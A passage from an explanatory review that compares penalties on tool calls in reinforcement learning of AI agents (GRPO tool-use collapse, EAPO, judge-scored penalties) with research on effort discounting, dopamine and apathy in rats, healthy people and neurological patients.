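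The reward in that run covered only accuracy and correct formatting. Li and colleagues cite ParaVT for the idea that penalising tool use favours guessing, but this collapse happened without such a penalty. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the overview often contains enough information to answer, so attempts with and without a tool earn similar rewards and the reward doesn't consistently favour using one.

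That explains why training didn't protect tool use, but not why tool use fell so fast. Formatting errors may be part of the reason. Before reinforcement learning, only 47% of sampled attempts contained a tool request that the software could read. Attempts that call a tool have more chances to contain a formatting error, which could act as a hidden penalty on tool use.

Yang and colleagues' main remedy is to make the overview insufficient more often. For each question, the training program randomly chooses an overview of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 frames and uses it for all eight attempts. Four frames from a 90-minute football match leave gaps of around 20 minutes, so the model has an advantage in attempts where it requests the right segment. With 64 frames, it can often do just as well by answering directly. They also reward well-formed tool calls and correct formatting.

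| Training | Tool calls per attempt | Accuracy on LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 2.50 | 58.0% |
| Examples, then ordinary GRPO | 0.02 | 57.5% |
| GRPO with varied overviews | 1.36 | 58.4% |
| Full method | 0.21 | 60.4% |
| Full method without the reward for tool calls | 0.04 | 57.2% |

Varying the overview did not sustain tool use in the full method without a direct reward for calling tools (last row). ActiveForager reports a similar result. About a quarter of its training questions came with frames at half the usual resolution, but the older model still never zoomed without the bonus for useful evidence.

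The differences in accuracy are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues did not repeat the whole training process to measure how much results vary by chance. The full method gained most over ordinary GRPO on LongVideoBench. On VideoMME without subtitles, accuracy was 62.0% with ordinary GRPO and 62.1% with the full method.

The full method restored tool use, but there is little sign that the finished model learned when it could do without the tool. In testing, it requested at least one segment on 99.6% to 100% of the questions in each benchmark, even though it already had a 64-frame overview. It always chose the most likely next word in these tests, whereas the calls in the table come from training, when it chose its words partly at random.

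The starting model also mattered here. Qwen2.5-VL made no tool calls during 520 steps of reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen3-VL trained on additional examples of tool use started out more accurate but also made no calls. Yang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that this version could answer correctly even from a reduced overview. In ActiveForager, the bonus raised Qwen2.5-VL's zoom rate from almost nothing to 12%, so a model with little initial tool use can still learn it.

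Even a model that keeps calling its tools may not gain much from them. Ma and colleagues tested models with and without a zoom tool throughout training, and most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Training mainly reduced the tool's harm, such as errors on questions the models could already answer, and made limited progress in correcting their other mistakes. If a model uses a tool poorly, it gains little accuracy, so a modest penalty is enough to make guessing score higher than using the tool.

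### Smaller penalties on harder questions

Chen and colleagues' method, EAPO (Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization), estimates whether a question needs a tool before penalising tool calls. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them with the tools switched off. If all the tool-free attempts fail and every correct attempt used at least one search, the first search carries no penalty. If any tool-free attempt succeeds, every call counts as extra.

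The size of the penalty depends on difficulty, *d*, which is the share of the 16 attempts that fail. EAPO multiplies the reward for an attempt by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta \times \text{extra calls}},$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty and is normally 1. If 15 of the 16 attempts are correct, one extra call reduces the reward for a correct answer by 59%. If only two are correct, it reduces the reward by 8%. The formula also creates a kind of curriculum, because the penalty stays small while the model is still getting most questions wrong.

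EAPO had higher average performance than ordinary GRPO on nine benchmarks and used fewer calls:

| Starting model | Relative gain in performance | Reduction in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.45% | 18.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.27% | 18.33% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 9.69% | 24.59% |

However, the reduction in tool calls was uneven. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average fell from 2.87 calls per question to 2.08 on the four benchmarks that test factual knowledge, but rose slightly from 0.96 to 0.99 on the five mathematics benchmarks. It still made about one call per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, although the original model had solved 90.2% of them without tools. It made about as many calls on the much harder AIME problems. The penalty therefore did little to stop the unnecessary calls on easy mathematics that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate the problem.

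Chen and colleagues argue that a uniform penalty such as OTC's discourages useful calls on hard questions, but they didn't test EAPO against OTC or any other uniform penalty. When they removed the penalty altogether, calls on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question, and the answer score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. This shows that some penalty helped, but not that scaling it by difficulty did. They never removed the tool-free attempts alone, so the effect of those attempts is unknown.

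*AdaTIR* (2026) also adapts its penalty to difficulty, and it does compare its method with OTC. It reports more than 3.6 times OTC's tool productivity on the 2024 AIME. But the main text gives every method a limit of one tool call per problem, while a note to the results gives OTC a limit of three. Productivity is calculated by dividing by the number of calls, so a difference in limits could account for part of the gap.

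### Penalising only unnecessary calls

A designer can also have another model judge each call. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spurious Tool Use* to stop a model from using tools for the wrong reasons. They trained the model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems. In one experiment, every factual question carried a label resembling a reference from a web index. The model learned to search when it saw the label, even on mathematics problems. It searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the label and 0.9% without it.

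The researchers then had a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary. The agent lost 0.5 points for each call judged unnecessary and nothing for the rest. Searches on labelled GSM8K problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on them rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. On a harder set of mathematics problems, searches fell from 22.6% to zero while accuracy rose slightly.

In principle, this kind of penalty avoids the guessing condition because it doesn't penalise useful calls. But the experiment doesn't show that the model kept making useful calls. It made almost no searches on mathematics problems, which would also be true of a model that had stopped searching altogether. To rule this out, the team would need to report how often the model searched on factual questions after training with the penalty, and how many it answered correctly. The experiment also had only one training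 run per condition and no comparison with a uniform penalty.

The method also depends on a reliable judge. If the judge wrongly rejects one needed call in five, the agent loses an average of 0.1 points per needed call. In the earlier example, a weighted penalty of that size made guessing at 70% accuracy score higher than using the tool at 78% when errors were not penalised.

It is hard to judge whether a tool call is necessary because the answer depends on the model. Yang and colleagues told the judge to accept a call only if "a competent model" could not answer without the tool, and to reject calls made only to double-check. But a small model may need a calculator for a problem that a larger one can solve without it, and a model that often makes mistakes may have good reason to check its work.

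Asking the agent may not solve this. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) found that models often misjudge when they need a tool. Wu trained simple estimators to predict that need from a model's internal activity, and using them to decide when to call a tool improved performance for most of the open-source models tested. EAPO's tool-free attempts show more directly whether this particular model can answer without help, although two attempts can't tell knowledge from luck.

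## How animals and people weigh reward against effort

Animals and people also turn down work when the reward is too small for the effort, but researchers have to infer the effort penalty from their choices. They offer a choice between a larger reward for more work and a smaller reward for less, and look for the point where the preference switches. The value of a reward usually falls as the effort needed to get it rises, which psychologists call *effort discounting*.

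The diagnostic test is harder to apply without a written objective. A rat that doesn't climb a barrier may find the effort too great for the reward, or it may not have learned what reward the climb brings.

### Four ways to discount a reward

Let *R* be the size of the reward, *E* the effort, and *k* how strongly a person dislikes effort, so that *k* serves as the penalty weight. The table shows what a reward of 10 is worth under the four main formulas when *k* is 1.

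| Formula | Value at *E* = 1 | Value at *E* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $R - kE$ | 9 | 5 |
| Quadratic (or parabolic), $R - kE^2$ | 9 | −15 |
| Hyperbolic, $R/(1 + kE)$ | 5 | 1.67 |
| Exponential, $Re^{-kE}$ | 3.68 | 0.07 |

(A *k* of 1 doesn't mean the same dislike of effort in every row, so the table is useful for comparing the shapes of the curves, not their heights.)

The linear and quadratic formulas subtract a penalty for effort, so they can push the value of a rewarded act below zero. At *E* = 5, someone who follows the quadratic formula would rather do nothing than work for the 10 points. The linear formula gives the same result once the effort exceeds 10. The hyperbolic and exponential formulas only shrink the reward towards zero. Someone who follows either of them will always do the work if the alternative is nothing, even when the reward is worth only 0.07 points to them, but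 at that value they would choose 2 points for no effort instead. OTC's tool penalty multiplies the reward, so it also only shrinks the reward towards zero.

The formulas also differ in how much each added unit of effort lowers the reward's value. Under the hyperbolic formula, the reduction shrinks from 5 points for the first unit to 0.33 for the fifth. Under the quadratic formula, it grows from 1 point to 9.

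### Which formula fits people

Chong, Apps and colleagues compared physical and mental effort in the same 34 young adults in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs* (2017). In the physical task, participants squeezed a grip for 14 seconds at 8% to 33% of their full strength. In the mental task, also 14 seconds long, they watched rapid streams of letters for a target digit while switching attention between left and right up to six times. After practising both, they chose between 1 credit for the easiest level and 2 to 10 credits for a harder one. They succeeded on more than 80% of practice trials, and their success rates didn't predict their choices, so fear of failure doesn't explain why they turned down hard offers.

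The quadratic formula best fitted choices about squeezing, and the hyperbolic formula best fitted choices about attention. A person's *k* for one task only weakly predicted their *k* for the other. Chong and colleagues caution that the shape of the curve for mental effort probably depends on which mental ability a task uses.

Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017), in *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, reached a different result using a questionnaire given to 114 adults. It offered imaginary payoffs of 80 to 3,000 Polish zlotys for 30 to 150 squeezes of a gripping device, or for the same number of sums with four-digit numbers. Among formulas with one adjustable number, the exponential one fitted individuals' answers best for both kinds of effort, and the quadratic one fitted worst.

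The formula that fit best overall subtracts *kE*^*s*, where *k* and *s* are both adjustable, so it includes the linear and quadratic formulas as special cases. The exponent that best fit the group's median choices about squeezing was about 1 at the smallest payoff and 3.3 at the largest, so a fixed exponent would have missed part of the pattern.

Other experiments on physical effort mostly suggest that added effort reduces a reward's value more when the effort is already high. Białaszek and colleagues describe a study by Hartmann and colleagues in which the quadratic formula fitted 18 of 24 people best and the hyperbolic formula fitted one best. In *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects*, an S-shaped curve predicted 84% of 23 people's choices, and a hyperbolic curve predicted 77%. *Effort and time costs influence motivational asymmetries in self-benefitting vs pro-environmental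 decisions* also supports the quadratic formula. On average, its participants discounted a reward more steeply when it went to an environmental cause than when they kept it, so *k* isn't a fixed trait of the person.

These results make it plausible that physical effort can outweigh a reward, but the experiments weren't good tests of that. Chong and colleagues' participants always had an easy paid option, so they would choose it whether the hard offer was worth half a credit to them or less than nothing. Białaszek and colleagues' questionnaire compared each job with smaller and smaller payments for no work, down to zero, so it couldn't measure a value below zero. A direct test has to remove the easy paid option.

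### Rats that stopped climbing

Salamone and colleagues used rats to study the role of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. They placed the rats in a T-shaped maze with four food pellets in one arm and two in the other. A 44 cm high barrier blocked the way to the four pellets.

Healthy rats usually climbed. In *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Depletions Alter Relative Response Allocation*, Cousins and colleagues (1996) injected the nucleus accumbens of rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine cells. The treated rats climbed much less and chose the two easy pellets more often throughout the three weeks of testing. *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* (Morita and Kato, 2018) reports that the toxin left about 20% to 24% of the normal amount of dopamine in an earlier experiment of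 this kind.

Another group of rats had four pellets behind the barrier and nothing in the open arm. After the same injection, these rats still climbed the barrier. They chose the blocked arm slightly less often at first but had recovered by the second week. So the rats in the first group could presumably have climbed too, but they switched to food that took less effort to reach, which is closer to task substitution than to inaction.

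The review *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) describes rats with reduced dopamine that still preferred four pellets to two when the maze had no barrier, so they could tell the amounts apart and remember where the food was. It also describes a dopamine-blocking drug that did not change which arm mice chose when both arms had a barrier.

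But the no-alternative result doesn't show whether effort subtracts from a reward's value or shrinks it by a percentage. Suppose each pellet is worth 1 point and climbing subtracts *c* points. A rat should climb for four pellets instead of taking two if *c* is below 2, and should climb instead of going hungry if *c* is below 4. If losing dopamine raised *c* from 1 to 3, the rats would behave just as they did. They would behave the same way if climbing instead shrank the four pellets to 40% of their value, or 1.6 points. Only a higher barrier or a smaller reward could distinguish the two accounts, because under subtraction the rats would eventually stay put.

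### Pressing a lever or eating what is there

Salamone and colleagues found the same pattern with levers. Rats could press a lever five times for a pellet they liked or eat ordinary lab chow from the cage floor. Healthy rats got most of their food by pressing. Low to moderate doses of dopamine-blocking drugs made them press less and eat much more chow. But when both foods were free, the drugs didn't change how much the rats ate or which food they preferred.

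Loss of appetite doesn't explain the switch to chow. Rats that had eaten beforehand pressed the lever less but also ate less chow, and appetite-suppressing drugs didn't cause the switch either.

Healthy animals also work less when an easier alternative is available. In one version of the task, the number of presses required for each pellet keeps rising until the rat gives up. Eight untreated rats pressed far less once chow was available in the cage. The point at which an animal quits therefore depends on both how much it wants the reward and what else it could do.

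In another experiment, rats chose between pressing a lever once for two pellets and pressing another up to 20 times for four. A dopamine blocker made them choose the harder lever less often, and the extra waiting time didn't explain this change. Later work with this task found that dopamine blockers affected choices about physical effort but not mental effort, which fits Chong and colleagues' finding that people discount rewards differently for physical and mental effort.

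### A higher cost or a weaker reward

Choices alone can't show whether less dopamine makes effort feel harder or rewards seem smaller, because halving the value of every reward ranks the options exactly as doubling the weight given to effort does. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, suggest that the treated rats learn from a weakened reward signal. If four pellets register as two and one pellet as a half, the gain from climbing falls from 3 pellets to 1.5, which may no longer justify the effort. The appetite checks don't rule this out, because they measure how hungry a rat is, not what it learns from its food.

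Their account predicts that on the first trial after the injection, before any new learning, rats will still choose the barrier but do so slowly.

Morita and Kato's simulation has no effort cost and represents the barrier as one more step between the rat and its food. Learned values fade by 1% at each moment, and dopamine normally raises them again when things go better than expected. When Morita and Kato cut this correction to a quarter of its normal size, the value of the blocked arm faded more because the food there was further away, and the simulated rat switched to the easy arm. To match the real rats fully, they also had to assume that the signal for food received grows stronger in the weeks after the injection. This would explain why treated rats were slow to set off only at first but kept preferring the easy arm.

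If this is right, the rats' behavior is closer to a learning trap than to the effect of a larger effort penalty. The climb would be as worthwhile as before, but the rats would no longer estimate its value accurately.

### How fast to work

An animal also has to decide how quickly to act, and a very slow animal can look as if it has given up. Niv and colleagues modelled this as a balance between two costs. Acting fast takes more energy, while acting slowly wastes time in which the animal could be earning other rewards. If an action takes τ seconds, the total is

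$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar{R}\,\tau,$$

where *C* sets the cost of haste and $\bar{R}$ is the animal's average net reward per second. The second term is an *opportunity cost*, the reward given up by spending time on this action. The best latency is where the slope is zero:

$$-\frac{C}{\tau^2} + \bar{R} = 0, \qquad \tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{\bar{R}}}.$$

The simulated pedestrians' energy use has the same form. A pedestrian who takes τ seconds to walk a metre uses 1.26/τ + 2.23τ joules per kilogram of body mass. The second term is the energy of standing, and it corresponds to the opportunity cost.

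With *C* = 1 and an average reward of 1 point per second, the animal should take 1 second per action. At 0.25 points per second it should take 2 seconds, and at 0.01 it should take 10. The penalty for effort and the animal's strength are the same in all three cases, so it slows down only because it loses less reward by waiting.

The average reward applies to everything the animal does. This explains why hungry rats do everything faster, even grooming, which earns no food. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so the rat gives up more reward for each second it spends grooming.

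A cost of haste can't by itself make an animal stop working for a reward, because the animal can always make the action cheaper by slowing down. Niv and colleagues' model also includes a fixed cost for each action, however slowly the animal performs it, and that can stop it. Suppose an action earns *r* points and has a fixed cost of *u*. If the animal simply repeats this action, its average net reward is

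$$\bar{R} = \frac{r - u - C/\tau}{\tau},$$

which is highest at τ = 2*C*/(*r* − *u*). As *u* approaches *r*, the best latency grows without limit, and once *u* exceeds *r* the animal should stop. The penalties on tool calls in language models are fixed costs of this sort, since a model can't make a search cheaper by doing it slowly.

The animal in this model maximises reward per second and uses no discount factor, so it avoids the problem that made standing still the best policy for the pedestrians.

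### Is dopamine the signal?

Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine signals the average reward to the brain. To simulate rats with reduced dopamine, they cut this signal by 60% and changed nothing else. The formula then gives a best latency about 1.58 times as long (1/√0.4).

This could explain another result from Salamone's laboratory. Rats with reduced dopamine pressed almost as often as healthy ones when each pellet took one press, but far less when it took many. In Niv and colleagues' simulation, pressing slows down in both cases, but a rat that gets a pellet for every press spends most of the session eating. If pressing takes up 10% of the rat's time, taking 1.58 times as long over each press lowers the total number of presses by about 5%. If pressing takes up 90%, the total falls by about 34%. A low total may therefore come from a slower pace throughout, not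 from a decision to quit when a pellet takes too many presses. Timing individual presses would help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence that dopamine signals the average reward is mixed. *Safety out of control*, a review, says that direct tests support a role for dopamine in how vigorously people work for rewards. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), which tested healthy people on two tasks, concludes that dopamine affects vigour in some other way. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, baseline dopamine was lower when the average reward was higher, the opposite of the prediction. The paper attributes this to the task, in which moving early tended to lose rewards, so a higher reward rate gave no reason to hurry. The formula for the best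 latency doesn't depend on dopamine's role, because the brain could track the average reward by other means.

### A fishing game with no prompts

Nair, Niyogi and colleagues (2023) tested the timing part of the theory on people in *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy*. In their game, each key press caught a fish, and players chose when to press without any cue on the screen. The price of a fish changed every 12 or 13 seconds, between 0.1 and 2.5 units of game money. In one half of the game, 3,000 units were worth £4, and in the other, £0.50. Twenty-one people played in a laboratory and 90 online.

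Players pressed faster when fish were worth more and when the game money was worth more, but that could just mean that people work harder for better pay. To test whether players cared about lost fishing time, Nair and colleagues made the fishing rod break now and then. Fixing it took five presses of another key and earned nothing, while the clock kept running. Players fixed the rod faster in the better-paid half, as expected if they cared about the lost time.

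The effect was small, though. Game money was worth eight times as much in the better-paid half, so if people valued it in proportion, the formula would predict latencies at least 65% shorter. Measured latencies fell by about 5% in the laboratory and 4% online, assuming the regression used natural logarithms. Part of the reason may be that there is a limit to how fast people can tap. In Nair and colleagues' own model, the subjective value of a reward can also change much less than its monetary value.

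Nair and colleagues expected apathetic people to be more sensitive to price, because motivated people would hurry even for small rewards. In the laboratory, players who sped up more for expensive fish scored higher on a behavioural apathy questionnaire (a correlation of 0.60). The online group as a whole showed no clear link. When the researchers split it by age, which they had not planned to do, they found a correlation of 0.50 among the 45 players aged 18 to 35 and no significant link among the older ones.

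The theory depends most on a link between apathy and rod-fixing speed, the game's purest measure of opportunity cost, but the two didn't correlate in either experiment. Kos and colleagues had earlier found no relationship between apathy and how long 39 young adults took to start an action, although their study prompted participants to respond.

*Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy* (Bonnelle, Veromann and colleagues, 2015) provides some independent support. In the study, 50 healthy people squeezed a grip for up to 10 pence or £1, and the payout depended on how hard they squeezed. People with more behavioural apathy raised their force more when the stake was higher or the money was easier to win. They squeezed less vigorously mainly when the stake was low and the task was hard.

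In Nair and colleagues' online experiment, the more apathetic young adults even pressed faster than the others when the pay was best. Like the rats with no food in the open arm, they worked when the reward clearly justified the effort. But the volunteers were healthy and their apathy was within the normal range, so the results may not apply to patients.

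## Apathy and abulia in patients

Some people with brain disease stop doing most of what they used to do, although they can still move, speak and understand. Doctors call this apathy, a loss of motivation that reduces self-generated, goal-directed behaviour. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* (Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues, 2018) estimates that it affects about half of people with Alzheimer's disease, probably around 30% of those with Parkinson's disease, and 15% to 30% of those with small vessel disease, which damages the brain's smallest blood vessels.

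Their review includes an interview with a patient who has small vessel disease. The patient used to read, sew, knit and shop, but now mostly watched television. When asked about reading, the patient said nothing was preventing it, and said of the wider change, "I just don't know what is stopping me really." The patient's mood was good, and the patient still enjoyed going to the cinema when a daughter arranged it.

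Severe apathy has several names. *Abulia* is a marked lack of initiative after brain damage that paralysis or loss of understanding can't explain. In *akinetic mutism*, a patient is awake but hardly moves or speaks. In *auto-activation deficit*, a patient is inert when left alone but can act when prompted. Doctors don't use these terms consistently, and Le Heron and colleagues list all three as other names for apathy.

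Abulia can follow damage to the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain. A similar state can follow damage to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that exchange signals with the frontal cortex. Béreau, Van Waes and colleagues (2023), in *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, list the caudate nucleus, the inner part of the globus pallidus and part of the thalamus as sites where damage has caused apathy. The worst cases usually have damage on both sides of the brain.

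*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes one such patient, KD, a 41-year-old man. Strokes had damaged his globus pallidus on both sides. He recovered physically within days, and neurologists found nothing wrong with his strength, coordination or walking. His intelligence was normal and he wasn't depressed. But he lost his job and then didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been keen on music, yet after moving flat he never set up his music system. He spent most of the day sitting at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

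KD could have set up the music system, so either the effort seemed too great to him or the music no longer seemed worth much. Both Béreau and colleagues and *The anatomy of apathy* allow for either explanation or a mixture.

### Why refusals alone can't settle it

Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, used a simple model of how people decide whether to accept an offer of reward for effort:

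$$\text{tendency to accept} = w_R \times \text{reward} - w_E \times \text{effort} + k.$$

Here $w_R$ is the weight a person gives to reward, and $w_E$ is the weight they give to effort, which corresponds to a designer's penalty weight. The constant *k* is the person's general willingness to accept, regardless of the offer. An S-shaped curve converts the tendency into a probability of accepting, so a tendency of 0 gives 50%, +2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%.

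Suppose a healthy person has reward and effort weights of 1 and a *k* of zero. One patient gives reward half its normal weight, and another gives effort double its normal weight. The table shows each person's tendency to accept three offers, with the probability in brackets.

| Offer | Healthy person | Reward weight halved | Effort weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 6, effort 4 | +2 (88%) | −1 (27%) | −2 (12%) |
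| Reward 9, effort 4 | +5 (99%) | +0.5 (62%) | +1 (73%) |
| Reward 6, effort 2 | +4 (98%) | +1 (73%) | +2 (88%) |

The last column is always twice the one before it. If both patients accepted every offer with a positive tendency and refused every offer with a negative one, they would therefore make the same choices on any set of offers.

Real choices are less consistent, which lets a researcher tell the patients apart. Adding 3 units of reward raises the tendency to accept by 3 in the healthy person and in the patient who gives effort too much weight, but by only 1.5 in the patient who undervalues reward. Removing 2 units of effort raises it by 4 in the patient who gives effort too much weight and by 2 in the other two people. A researcher who varies reward and effort separately can therefore estimate both weights from how steeply acceptance changes with each.

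The method depends on patients choosing about as consistently as everyone else. If a patient gave effort twice the weight but also chose more erratically, so that every influence on choice was halved, their choices would look exactly like those of a patient who gave reward half the weight. A measure of reward that doesn't depend on choices would help.

### Small vessel disease

Le Heron, Manohar and colleagues (2018) used both kinds of measure in *Dysfunctional effort-based decision-making underlies apathy in genetic cerebral small vessel disease*. They studied 19 people with CADASIL, an inherited form of small vessel disease that appears early enough in life that few patients also have Alzheimer's disease. Eleven of the patients were apathetic and eight were not. The controls were 19 healthy people of similar age.

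Each participant saw 180 offers, each drawn as a cartoon tree holding 1 to 15 apples worth a penny apiece. To win the apples, the participant had to squeeze a handle at 10% to 80% of their maximum strength. Anyone who refused earned nothing and waited as long as the squeeze would have taken, so refusing did not end the session sooner. This experiment tested whether people would rather do nothing, unlike the experiments in which healthy volunteers always had an easy paid option.

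The apathetic patients accepted 14 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients, who behaved much like the controls. The gap between the two patient groups depended on the reward (P = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect in about 3% of studies) but not measurably on the effort (P = 0.63). Apathetic patients turned down more of the small rewards but accepted the large ones as often as the others, even when they had to squeeze hard.

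Le Heron and colleagues then fitted a model in which effort shrinks the reward exponentially instead of being subtracted from it. Apathetic patients had a lower reward weight than the other patients (P = 0.004), but the two groups' effort weights and constants didn't differ significantly.

The second experiment measured how far people's pupils widened when they heard how much money they could win for a quick eye movement. Pupils normally widen more for 50 pence than for nothing, but in apathetic patients they widened about equally for both. Across all participants, those with weaker pupil responses tended to have lower reward weights in the apple task (a correlation of 0.45). This makes it less likely that erratic choices explain the low reward weight. Erratic choices should also have made the patients refuse more of the best offers, which they didn't.

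Apathetic patients succeeded on about 97% of the squeezes they attempted, so they had little reason to fear failure. They were more depressed than the other patients, but depression didn't predict how many offers people accepted.

The study had only 19 patients, though, so it can't rule out a role for effort. It could easily have missed a moderate difference in the effort weight, and finding a significant result for reward but not for effort doesn't prove that the two differ. Le Heron and colleagues call for a replication in other patients. *Apathy in small vessel cerebrovascular disease is associated with deficits* (Saleh, Le Heron and colleagues, 2021) later linked apathy in small vessel disease to the same kind of decision.

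It is also hard to call any single refusal a mistake, because someone who won't squeeze a handle at 80% of their strength for a penny may not think the penny is worth the effort. Le Heron and colleagues argue that the small rewards matter because they resemble those of everyday activities, which these patients also neglect.

### A different pattern in Parkinson's disease

The same group gave the apple task to 39 people with Parkinson's disease, 21 of them apathetic, in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* (Le Heron, Plant and colleagues, 2018). Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and most patients take drugs to make up for the loss. Each patient did the task once on their usual drugs and once after going without them overnight.

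On their drugs, apathetic patients accepted 10 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients. Le Heron and colleagues again conclude that small rewards had lost their pull. But the statistics are quite different from those for small vessel disease:

| Did the effect of apathy depend on ... | Small vessel disease | Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|
| the reward? | Yes (P = 0.028) | No (P = 0.63) |
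| the effort? | No (P = 0.63) | Yes (P = 0.014) |
| the combination of the two? | No (P = 0.25) | Yes (P = 0.004) |

Effort influenced apathetic patients' choices less than it influenced those of other patients, which goes against the idea that apathetic patients give effort too much weight. They mainly refused offers of small rewards, particularly when the squeeze was easy. If they had given effort too much weight, they should have refused more of the hard squeezes. They also didn't rate the squeezes as more demanding.

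Reward changed both groups' choices by about the same amount, so the result isn't clear evidence of a low reward weight either. A lower constant could explain refusals of small, easy offers, because *k* matters most when there is little reward or effort to outweigh it. A patient with a lower constant would be reluctant to act at all, but a large enough reward would overcome the reluctance. However, apathy had no significant overall effect in this analysis (P = 0.14), so a lower constant is only a possibility.

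Patients on their drugs accepted 6 percentage points more offers, mostly ones that combined high effort with high reward, whether or not they were apathetic. They also squeezed slightly harder than they needed to. Patients off their drugs therefore resemble the rats that stopped climbing for extra food when they lost dopamine, but apathetic patients differed from other patients in another way. Le Heron and colleagues conclude that a shortage of dopamine alone probably doesn't explain apathy in Parkinson's disease.

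Costello and colleagues used a shorter version of the task to study depression, which overlaps with apathy but isn't the same thing. They tested 62 people with Parkinson's disease, half of them depressed, along with 34 people who had depression alone and 29 healthy people. The depressed Parkinson's patients had a lower reward weight than any other group. Dopamine drugs raised the reward weight of Parkinson's patients who weren't depressed but had no measurable effect on it in those who were.

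They found no difference between the groups in the effect of effort, but the estimate was very imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of effort's effect on the odds of accepting in depressed Parkinson's patients to its effect in healthy people ran from 0.04 to 393, where 1 means no difference. For reward, the interval ran from 1.30 to 2.60. The study is good evidence that reward influenced these patients less than healthy people, but very weak evidence that effort influenced both groups equally.

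Higher apathy scores were also associated with a lower reward weight across all participants, but the association disappeared once Costello and colleagues accounted for participants' groups. The result may therefore reflect depression in Parkinson's disease more than apathy.

### Evidence that points to effort, or to neither weight

In their second experiment, Bonnelle and colleagues gave an earlier version of the apple task to 30 healthy young adults. Apathy scores were related to the effort a person would make for the smallest rewards, but not to the reward weight, the effort weight or the constant.

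The choice model helps to explain this result. A person is undecided when the tendency to accept is zero, so the effort they are just willing to make is

$$\text{effort} = \frac{w_R}{w_E} \times \text{reward} + \frac{k}{w_E}.$$

The last term is the effort a person would make for almost no reward. It was lower in people who reported taking less initiative (a correlation of 0.57), and this link remained after Bonnelle and colleagues controlled for depression and loss of pleasure. They interpret it as effort feeling more burdensome to these people when rewards are small. But the term combines the constant with the effort weight, so the same result could come from a lower general willingness to act. The result also fits the refusals of small, easy offers by patients with Parkinson's disease, though the volunteers in this study were healthy.

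Park, Lee and Jhung (2025) give more direct support to the effort explanation in *Cognitive effort devaluation and the salience network*. They tested 43 people who were not taking psychiatric drugs, using a task in which four light bulbs lit up one at a time. In the easy version, people pressed the key for the bulb that was lit. In the hard version, they pressed the key for the bulb that had been lit two steps earlier. They won money or avoided losing it by answering correctly.

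Park and colleagues fitted a model with separate parameters for learning, dislike of losses, impatience over gains, impatience over losses, and how much mental effort reduced the value of monetary rewards. Only the effort parameter predicted a combined score for depression and lack of motivation. People whose valuations dropped more with effort had higher scores.

This study is a poor test of the central question, though. The model had no parameter for how much a person cared about rewards, so it couldn't test low interest in rewards against effort as an explanation. Participants also didn't choose whether to do the task. Park and colleagues inferred the effect of effort from accuracy, which was about 98% in both versions and slightly higher in the hard one, perhaps because everyone did it second, after practising on the easy one. Only two participants scored above the usual cutoff for apathy,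 so the result mainly concerns ordinary differences in motivation.

The answer may also depend on the disease. Costello and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Le Bouc and colleagues identify effort avoidance as a core mechanism of apathy in frontotemporal dementia. Doctors diagnose apathy from what patients do, so a patient who gives too much weight to effort and one who gives too little weight to reward could both meet the definition.

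### When reward registers but doesn't lead to action

An experiment on patients with basal ganglia damage suggests a third possibility. Bonnelle and colleagues describe this grip-force experiment from Pessiglione's research group, in which people squeezed a handle to win money and won a larger share of the sum on offer if they squeezed harder. Patients who had become apathetic after the damage adjusted their force less than usual when the sum changed. Yet their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, still increased for larger sums.

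These patients apparently registered that more money was at stake but didn't squeeze harder for it. The choice model would give them a low reward weight, because reward had little influence on what they did, but it would be misleading to say that they didn't value the money. The patients with small vessel disease seem different, since their pupils hardly responded to the size of the reward. But pupil size and skin conductance are different measures, and none of these studies measured both in the same patients.

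Adam and colleagues studied the link between reward and action in KD by tracking his eye movements. In one task, a target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side earned money. Healthy people looked at targets on the rewarded side an average of 13 milliseconds sooner than those on the other side. KD took 235 milliseconds to look at the rewarded side and 236 to look at the other.

In the second task, a traffic light showed red, then amber for an unpredictable time, and KD had to move his eyes when it turned green. The reward started at 150 pence and shrank rapidly with each millisecond of delay, while moving before green brought a fine of 10 pence. People need about 200 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement, so KD could win a large sum only if he started preparing during amber and risked the fine.

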